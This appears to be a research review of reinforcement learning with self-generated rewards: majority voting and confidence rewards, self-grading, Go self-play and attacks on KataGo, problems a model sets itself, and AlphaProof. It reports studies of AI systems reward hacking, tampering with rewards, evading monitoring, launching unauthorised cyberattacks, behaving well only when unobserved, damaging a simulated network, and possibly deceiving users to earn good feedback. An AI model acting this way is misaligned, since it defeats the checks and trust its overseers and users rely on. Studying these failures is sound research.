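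*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports mixed results from an attempt to reproduce the spread with open models. The researchers trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the instructions described the cheats but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. When the models had learned about the cheats only from invented documents, the two Olmo models cheated and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

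Cheating did not consistently lead to other misconduct. One of the worst models misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average across six tests, mostly because of a 65% rate on one test of whether it would frame a colleague. On three of the other five tests, the rate was between 2.5% and 5.5%. In two models, misconduct had already increased after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this increase in its own experiment. Some of the other misconduct may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

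The model may also misbehave only when it expects a reward. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus that was trained on 80 real tasks its developers knew it could exploit. In simulated tests, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. But it behaved well in tests where nothing obvious was grading it, so ordinary conversations might not have revealed the problem.

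Anthropic has found this kind of problem hard to detect in its own models. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving them, it reported that its pre-release tests had not shown how severe the misalignment was. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going outside the permitted targets.

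## What happens when a model grades its own work?

A checker needs something to compare an answer with, such as a known solution or a set of tests, and many problems have neither. A model can still grade its own answers to these problems, so producing both the answers and the grades takes only computing power. In Constitutional AI, the model judges its answers against written principles. Other methods instead reward the model for consistency between its answers or for confidence in them.

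### Rewards from agreement and confidence

In *majority voting*, the model answers a question several times, and the training program treats the most common final answer as correct. Answers that match it earn 1 and the others earn 0. Confidence rewards instead use the probabilities that the model gives to its own words. One version, which He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer:

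$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens.

Using majority voting to set rewards can bring large early gains. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%, although they warn that the model may have seen those problems before. At the start of training in that study, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. For example, a model might give 16 answers, of which two agree on the same wrong number and the other 14 are all different, with one of them right. The majority answer is wrong, but 13 of the 16 rewards are right, because 13 wrong answers earn nothing.

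### Sharpening

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out what majority voting does to a question with two possible answers, A and B. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers A, and let it answer three times. With a simple training rule, three As raise the log-odds of A by $1-p$, in units of the learning rate, and three Bs lower them by $p$. When the answers split two to one, the effects cancel on average. The average push is therefore

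$$p^3(1-p) - (1-p)^3 p = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

If the model gives A 60% of the time, the push is +0.048 and A becomes more common. At 40%, the push is −0.048 and A becomes rarer. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so this happens whether or not A is correct.

He et al. prove a similar result for any number of possible answers. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, training to the optimum on the majority answer multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{1/\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the most common answer starts at 40%, its share rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. Real training takes smaller steps, but as long as the majority answer stays the same, the model ends up always giving that answer. He et al. also show that confidence rewards shift probability further toward answers the model already favours.

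Collecting more votes makes the majority more certain but not more correct. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives a bound for questions on which the correct answer is already the most common one. If it leads the runner-up by $\Delta$ and there are $m$ possible answers, the chance that $G$ votes pick a wrong answer is at most

$$(m-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2}$$

If a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and a single wrong answer 40% of the time, the chance that a majority vote picks the wrong one is at most 13.5% with 100 votes and 0.03% with 400. If those shares are reversed, the same limits apply to the chance that the vote picks the correct answer. In an experiment in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using more votes per question made training steadier. But when a small model trained on its own majority answers to AIME 2025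 problems, and nearly all of those answers were wrong, its agreement with itself approached 100% and its accuracy fell to zero.

On hard problems, the majority answer among a model's attempts is often wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this happens much more often as difficulty rises, and Gupta and Joshi give its figures as 26% of questions on MATH-500 and 73% on AIME 2024. Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right. In a model that *RESTRAIN* (2025) examined after training, the chance that the majority answer was right fell almost linearly as fewer answers agreed with it.

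Average accuracy can stay the same even when a model loses the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a model solves one problem 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. Complete sharpening raises the first rate to 100% and lowers the second to zero, but the average stays at 50%. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which three models together lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

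### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewards based on majority voting worked at least as well as rewards based on true answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The team varied four training settings across five kinds of self-reward, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even with the best-performing settings combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

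The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers very short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding average confidence per token led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's next-word predictions are from uniform guessing.

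The team then varied the number of problems while keeping training at 600 steps, with 32 problems in each step. Smaller sets therefore got more repetition:

| Problems in the training set | Times the model practised each one | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | About 38 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | About 1 | Reward hacking |

Sets of 2,048 and 8,192 problems also led to reward hacking. When the team repeated the runs with three random seeds, training on 32 problems never caused collapse and training on 512 always did. More data made the outcome worse, even with the same amount of training.

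He and colleagues suggest that a model training on a few problems memorises isolated answers without changing its general behaviour, whereas training on hundreds of problems forces a broader change. In support, they found that after 600 steps the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A twofold difference is modest, so this is weak evidence for their explanation.

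In another experiment, the model was trained on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for confidence. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

### How wrong votes can still help

Training on a problem rarely corrected the model's answer to it, so any broader improvement has to come from the effect on other problems. To test this, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers in training was correct, but the model's scores on two other sets of competition problems had risen.

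The researchers' explanation is that sharpening also makes the model favour its preferred answers on problems it wasn't trained on, where those answers may be right. In a smaller test, they trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the most rewarded answer was usually wrong. Each time, the model's answers to two problems that were not in training changed from wrong to right.

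In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) studied how one problem affects another by comparing the updates that majority answers and true answers would cause on the same responses. A problem's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch. In one model's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but Wilson and colleagues calculated that the combined update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

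More training problems can help when a model grades its own work, because errors that point in unrelated directions partly cancel when the updates are added. With 100 times as many problems, the total of these errors is only about 10 times as large. The correct part of each update points in a shared direction, so its total is 100 times as large. In five models, the errors from majority voting were about as scattered as those from a random reward, and the expected update pointed in the same direction as with true answers.

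The errors cancel only if they are unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the true marks at random, the direction of the update did not change. When they reversed the same share by a rule that rejected the longest correct answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction. Even with majority voting, the agreement holds only for individual updates, and a model trained on true answers still performed better in the end.

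### Why more problems can make collapse likelier

When a model grades its own work, errors that start out scattered can converge on the same answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer "1" to every question. The reward rose to nearly its maximum, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of questions whose true answer is 1.

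Ding offers an explanation for why this happens with large training sets. In Ding's model there are $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, A and B. The log-odds of A on problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is a bias that all the problems share, and $\lambda$ (here not a penalty) is the strength of the coupling. In a language model, $v$ might be a preference for a certain number or format. Writing $F$ for the push $p(1-p)(2p-1)$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate, training changes the log-odds at the average rate

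$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}$$

The first term sharpens the model's answer to that problem. It is divided by $N$ because each problem gets only its share of the training. The second term contains $\overline F$, the average push over all the problems, because every problem contributes to the shared bias.

Suppose the model answers A 60% of the time on half the problems and B 60% of the time on the other half. The pushes towards A and B cancel, and $\overline F$ is zero. Random variation in the model's answers then creates a slight shared bias towards A, moving the first group to 61% and the second to 59%. The push towards A is now 0.052 and the push towards B is only 0.044, so the bias grows. This continues while the favoured answers are below about 79%. Above that level, the push weakens as the model becomes more confident, which counteracts a shared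 bias.

Collapse is therefore a race. Adding problems slows the sharpening of each one but not the growth of the shared bias, which has more time to take over before the problems become confident. Ding calculates the critical number of problems as

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\!\big(F^\star/F(a)\big)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the random tip that starts the process, $F(a)$ is the push at the model's initial confidence, and $F^\star$ is the largest possible push, about 0.096. The numerator is only a rough estimate. In simulations, collapse began when $\lambda^2 N \ln(F^\star/F(a))$, which measures how much the shared bias is amplified, reached about 2.6, so that value can replace the numerator. At an initial confidence of 60%, the logarithm in the denominator is $\ln(0.096/0.048)$, or about 0.70. A coupling of 0.1 then gives

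$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{0.01 \times 0.70} \approx 370$$

and a coupling of 0.2 gives about 93. With a coupling of 0.1 and an initial confidence of 70%, the critical number is about 1,900. If every problem starts above 79%, the theory predicts no collapse for any number of problems.

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. As predicted, collapse became more common with more problems and with less confident starting models. A version of the network that cancelled any shared preference for one answer never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back in, collapse returned, and a strong enough bias caused it in nearly every run.

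Predicting which networks would collapse was harder. Ding measured the couplings before training and simulated the outcome. The predictions ranked the networks fairly well by risk, but they correctly put the risk above or below 50% in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. They usually underestimated the risk. For one network, the theory predicted no growth in the shared bias, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The couplings in some networks changed during training, which explains part of the error but not those 17 runs.

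Ding also tested a proposed remedy, a reward for keeping the answers balanced between the two options across each batch. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but it settled on another pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance. Ding did not test pretrained language models, and nobody has measured their couplings, so it is unknown whether the formula would predict the threshold that He and colleagues found between 128 and 512 problems.

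### A model as its own checker

A model can also judge its answers explicitly. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to follow instructions such as "use exactly three bullet points". Another model turned each request into a checklist, and the reward was the share of items that an answer satisfied. When the model being trained graded its own answers, it drifted towards approving everything. Its score on IFEval, which uses exact rules to check whether answers follow instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

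Dash and colleagues identify two causes. A model tends to be overconfident about the kinds of answer it is likely to write, so it makes mistakes when grading its own answers. The same parameters also write and grade the answers, so an update can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the grading more lenient, and the reward doesn't show which happened. If a separate, fixed checker does the grading, training can change only the answers.

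Freezing the checker is not enough if its judgement is poor. When the team used a frozen copy of the original model, 200 steps of training left the score at 73.8%. Replacing it with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, raised the score to 84.0%. To stabilise self-marking, the team trained the model on checklist items with known correct marks and on recent examples of its own marking, had it judge each item several times, and penalised approvals on answers that had failed. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, though it did not rely entirely on its own judgement because the known marks supplied outside information.

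How well a model judges its own work also depends on whether it scores solutions separately or compares them. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem on which a model gave 12 of its 16 solutions a score of 10 out of 10, although only four were correct. It then chose a solution that was too slow, but when it compared solutions in pairs, it chose a correct one. On a set of programming contests, comparing solutions instead of scoring them separately raised another model's accuracy from 66.1% to 73.3%.

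Singh and colleagues also trained a model to write and compare programs at the same time, using real test results to reward both tasks. Even then, they had to prevent two shortcuts. The model could avoid large errors by giving every program a middling score, so they rewarded only scores close to the correct extreme. It could also write empty programs, which are easy to mark as wrong, so they included at least one correct program in every comparison.

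Self-checking is more promising when checking is much easier than solving. A study by He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination is hard, but checking it takes only arithmetic. The model's grading became less accurate around step 200, as training exploited its mistakes, and then recovered, while its real performance kept rising. A version that already followed instructions well improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The untuned version was less reliable and worked with only one of the two prompts for checking.

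### Which models can learn from themselves

If self-rewards mainly reinforce the answers a model already tends to give, their value depends on its earlier training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen and Llama models in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* Majority voting helped only the Qwen models that had extra training in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved at science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Using self-certainty as the reward led to collapse in every setting.

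The team then took a Llama model that had failed and trained it on 43,500 mathematics problems with full written reasoning, after which majority voting improved its results. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect. Another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the gains larger, but only in combination with the written reasoning. Rahman and colleagues think the reasoning examples helped because the model's steps then more often supported its answers. Here more data did make up for a weak reward, but the data came from outside the model and was added before the self-grading began.

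He et al. found that how soon training collapses also depends on the model. With majority voting, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a related Qwen model that had already been trained in reasoning stayed accurate throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training on correct answers. A short run of self-grading can therefore help developers choose which model to train, even if they discard the model that run produces.

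### A few labels from outside

Some remedies use only the model's own answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO, the training method that compares answers within a group, gives the biggest boost to each answer in a small majority. If a share $f$ of the answers agree, each of them has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

The advantage is 2.6 when 2 of 16 answers agree, but 0.4 when 14 agree. Small majorities are also the least reliable, so the paper withholds positive rewards when the votes are scattered. Withholding them cannot help when the model is consistently wrong. Gupta and Joshi conclude that stabilising methods that use no outside information delay collapse but cannot correct a systematically wrong consensus.

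Even an inaccurate outside check can help. Gupta and Joshi report a study that used a tool to verify answers and gave the verified ones more weight in the vote. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool approved were correct, but the weighted vote beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made the results worse. In another study, a majority answer counted as correct only if a formal proof of it passed Lean, a program that checks proofs. Models trained this way did about as well as models trained on true answers, with average scores of 35.40 and 35.56 in one case.

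True labels for a minority of problems can also be enough. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that wrong majority answers were the main cause of collapse. Training stayed stable when they left out the problems with such answers. To find which problems are most worth labelling, they measured how much a true label would change the advantages of the model's answers.

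Suppose a model gives eight answers and four of them agree on a wrong one. If three of the others are correct, majority voting rewards the four and penalizes the three, and the true label reverses this. The distance between the two lists of advantages is then 5.3. If none of the eight is correct, the true label gives every answer an advantage of zero. The model is no longer trained toward the wrong answer, but it also learns nothing from the problem, and the distance is only 2.8. True labels are therefore most valuable for problems that the model often solves but where a wrong answer gets more votes.

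Labelling the problems with the largest distances gave the biggest gains in the team's comparison. With the same number of labels, choosing problems at random or by how scattered the answers were still ended in collapse. The comparison unfairly favoured the targeted method, because calculating the distance requires the true answer. For practical use, the team trained a small classifier to estimate the distance from the votes, the lengths of the answers and the model's internal activity. With true labels for 20% of the problems, this version consistently beat majority voting in mathematics and logic, and came much closer to the results of labelling every problem.

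## Is an exact objective with unlimited self-play enough?

A model that grades its own work can settle on wrong answers because it has no outside standard of correctness. Board games provide such a standard. The rules of Go determine the winner of every finished game, and a program that plays against itself can generate as many games as its computers allow. This is the most favourable case for self-generated data because neither biased raters nor a shortage of examples can cause a failure.

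### Learning Go from the rules

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. A year later Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play:

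1. A neural network, which starts with random parameters, looks at a position and estimates how good each move is and who will win.
2. Before each move, a search uses these estimates to explore 1,600 continuations. The moves it explores most are usually better than the network's own first choices.
3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner. The improved network then guides the next games.

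The program can teach itself because the search always gives the network something better to imitate. In a version that trained for 40 days, the network alone had a rating of 3,055, and the network with search had 5,185. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of games. The rules are just as important, because they give the correct result even for games unlike any that people have played.

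After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. A similar network that learned from human games was better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero played better than it within 24 hours of training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The resulting program, AlphaZero, won 28 of 100 games against the champion chess program Stockfish and drew the rest.

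Even in Go, the designers had to adjust the objective. Human scoring rules are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp–Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any position. The team still scored AlphaGo Zero's matches by Chinese rules.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo also learned from self-play, and its training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. The team trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, switching to stronger versions as the attacker began to win. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

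The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. When KataGo played without search, the attacker got it to pass while a few of the attacker's stones remained in KataGo's territory. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and under Tromp–Taylor rules KataGo got no points for that territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them, so this failure depends partly on the difference between computer and human rules. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

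They then trained another attacker against the corrected program. This attacker's method does not depend on how the game is scored. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which the team estimates is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

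The attacker is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time. The expert even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

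### Why self-play missed the ring

Idealised self-play leads in theory to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but in practice a program meets only opponents that share its weaknesses. If KataGo builds a vulnerable ring in self-play and its opponent also evaluates the ring as safe, the opponent doesn't capture it, and the result of the game then makes the ring look safe.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, gave a simpler reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attacks. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn how to handle them, and what it learns about ordinary groups does not carry over well. If rings decided one self-play game in 100,000, a network that misjudged every ring would lose at most 0.001% more of its games, too few for training to reliably correct the error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same arithmetic in their condition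 for an unintended goal to survive.

AlphaGo Zero's designers did vary its games by adding random noise to the choice of moves. The noise helps the program discover a single good move, but a long plan is much harder to find by chance. If a plan needs 20 particular moves, and the program would play each one 10% of the time, the chance of playing them all is $0.1^{20}$, or one in a hundred billion billion. The attacker found its plan because training rewarded it for beating KataGo in particular.

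The objective was therefore correct, but self-play rarely reached the positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly. More self-play of the same kind would mostly add positions that KataGo already handles well.

### Adding the missing positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games in positions where a ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning unless KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

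Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three broader defences:

- KataGo's developers continued adding positions from known attacks.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo.
- They trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can directly compare distant parts of the board. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view from small neighbourhoods.

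They trained new attackers against each defence:

| Defence | Attack | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separate attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

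The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the separate attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing the defender had used.

Most of the attacks differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the networks did not generalise well from one to another. Wu lists many other details that can vary, including how many empty points each group has and whether there is a ring inside the ring. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of details, and an attacker needs only one combination that the defender has not learned.

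In the "gift" attack, by contrast, KataGo gives away two stones, predicting a partial recapture, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocks it. Wu explains that the type of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. When Wu changed the rule in the positions the attack creates, the network's predictions stayed the same. KataGo had exact rules, and its network received information about superko, but training did little to teach the network to use it.

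Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is a cause, since changing the type of network did not help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) complicates this with results from networks trained on a million games between strong human players. Starting from 24 saved positions containing rings, a convolutional network lost to the original attacker 70% of the time, while a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers lost 24% of the time. The convolutional network had the weakness without any self-play, perhaps because human experts rarely build large rings either. Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, though newly trained attackers had defeated the earlier defences.

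Once someone has found a particular attack, more training data can teach a program to resist it with fairly little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest more efficient ways to find attacks, training against a varied population of players, and letting a program keep learning while people attack it.

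### Problems that a model sets itself

Go supplies its own starting position, but a model that practises programming or mathematics needs problems to solve. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model both set the problems and solve them. As task-setter, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, it gets part of this and has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. The computer also checks the solver's answer by running code.

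The task-setter should choose problems that are hard but possible. If the solver succeeds on a share $s$ of its attempts, the task-setter's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A problem earns 0.875 if the solver gets it right one time in eight, and 0.125 if seven times in eight.

Training on these problems raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 10.9 points, and that of a related coding model by 15.2 points. Across coding and mathematics, the coding model averaged 1.8 points higher than the best comparable models trained on problems supplied by people. Larger models gained more. "Zero data" means that this stage used no outside problems or answers, although the models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

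The task-setter can earn a high reward for problems that teach the solver nothing. If it writes a program that prints a random digit, the solver guesses correctly about one time in ten, so the problem can earn a reward near 0.9. Zhao and colleagues therefore use Python to filter the problems before the solver trains on them.

### What happens without the filter

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing that filter. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write programs and predict their output. The filter admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without it, any response in a readable format was admitted.

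They also varied the rewards. The solver's reward was either exact, based on the program's real output, or based on agreement with its other attempts, much like majority voting. The task-setter's reward depended on how often the solver failed, judged against either the real output or the output the task-setter had claimed. The team repeated everything in a much simpler programming language. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the simpler language.

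| Filter | Task-setter's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Simpler language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
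| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every combination of rewards worked with the filter on, even when the solver never received an exact mark, and every one failed with the filter off. The runs lasted at most 700 steps, and He and colleagues' best settings for agreement rewards took longer than that to fail, so these results don't show that such rewards stay safe indefinitely.

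The simpler language helps to explain the failures. A Python program's output can depend on random choices inside Python or on how the computer displays decimals. When such programs filled the training data, the solver could learn very little even from marks based on the real output. The simpler language has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and every valid program gives exactly one whole number, so a solver with exact marks stayed near its starting accuracy even without the filter.

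Agreement rewards failed in both languages, so ambiguous output can't be the whole cause. In Python without the filter, the solver's attempts agreed almost completely within about 200 steps, but almost none were correct. The solver can earn this reward even on a problem with no clear answer by giving the same answer every time. Bad problems could therefore earn higher rewards than good ones.

Surprisingly, when the solver learned from agreement and the filter was off, Python training collapsed faster with a task-setter that knew the real outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that this task-setter wrote cleaner, more regular programs, so the solver's attempts could agree sooner. If so, the better problems taught the solver to agree with itself faster. The effect may be limited to speed, since both Python runs ended near zero accuracy, and in the simpler language the solver ended with higher accuracy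 under the better-informed task-setter (0.38 against 0.18).

The filter did not have to be perfect. When the team trained with agreement rewards and let through 20% of the programs that failed the filter's test, Python accuracy was still 0.65, but at 40% it fell to 0.004. An average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting level at 40%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the collapse. The training data contained an earlier warning, since the gap between the solver's agreement and its real accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44 with just 5% let through.

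The supply of problems was also limited. With a strict filter, fewer than 1% of the task-setter's proposals eventually entered the training data, mostly because they were no longer at a useful level of difficulty. Once the solver had to reuse old problems, it improved more slowly and then stopped improving. Letting in more faulty programs did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside from time to time.

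### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, which is a stricter check than running a program. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system inspired by AlphaZero that learns to write such proofs. According to Nature Asia (2025), a program translated problems into 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

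The check applies to the formal statement, which may not mean the same as the original problem. Suppose the problem is to prove that there are infinitely many primes. One correct translation is that for every number $n$ there is a number $p$ that is prime and greater than $n$:

$$\forall n\ \exists p\ (p \text{ is prime} \wedge p > n)$$

A translator might write "if" instead of "and":

$$\forall n\ \exists p\ (p \text{ is prime} \Rightarrow p > n)$$

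Choosing $p = 4$ proves this for every $n$, because 4 is not prime and so the condition never applies. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof has nothing to do with how many primes there are.

A mistranslated statement does little harm in training, because it is still a valid exercise and Lean still checks each attempt correctly. If the mistranslation makes the statement false, the system can practise disproving it. AlphaProof can therefore use a very large and imperfect collection of problems. But if many of them have accidental loopholes, the system wastes a lot of effort on easy proofs.

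A verified proof answers the original question only if the question was translated correctly into a formal statement, and no number of verified proofs can show that it was. People translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand. Checking a translation is still much easier than checking a whole proof, because a mathematician needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses. A surprisingly short proof can also be a sign that the problem was mistranslated.

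### Rewards from the world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton want to extend this kind of learning well beyond games and proofs. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data is yielding less and less progress and limits systems to what people already know. They think future agents should learn mainly from long periods of interaction with the world. Rewards would come from measured consequences, such as exam results or energy use, instead of a person's opinion of an action before its effects are known.

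Silver and Sutton give the example of a user who wants to get fitter. The system might turn this goal into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the formula according to how satisfied the user says they are. A little human feedback could then guide a great deal of learning. They think people could correct a badly chosen reward in the same way before it does serious harm.

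In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) built a small system on a similar principle. A language model explored a simulated computer network and tried to free up storage space, which it could in principle use for copies of itself. The team kept only the runs that gained space and trained the next version of the model on them. In separate tests, the average gain per run rose from about 5 gigabytes to 18 after one round of training and 26 after twelve.

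Dodgson and colleagues argue that their system cannot exploit a proxy, because storage is itself the resource that keeps it running. But they chose storage as the measure of success, and the model's instructions were to look for space. Some runs ended because the model had damaged the simulated network so badly that it no longer worked. Storage was measured exactly, but the measure left out whether the computers still worked, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender ignored the attributes missing from its objective.

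The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more general objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Byrnes agrees that learning from experience could produce very capable agents, but argues that nobody knows which reward would make such an agent care about people. A capable agent rewarded for the user's satisfaction may find that deceiving or pressuring the user works better than helping. Human instincts include rewards that make most people care about others to some extent, but researchers do not yet know how to write an equivalent for a machine.

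The dispute is partly about whether people can correct a reward in time. User feedback works well when mistakes are visible and the agent can't influence the reports. If a fitness agent recommends too much running, the user will soon report sore knees. But if the agent has learned to persuade the user that everything is fine, it will get good reports, and more experience will make it more persuasive.

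Learning from experience has an advantage over KataGo's training because an agent that keeps learning after release meets the situations its users face and can learn from its failures there. KataGo could learn from losing a ring of stones because it lost the game under the rules, but a fitness agent can learn from a bad recommendation only if its reward falls when the user's health gets worse.
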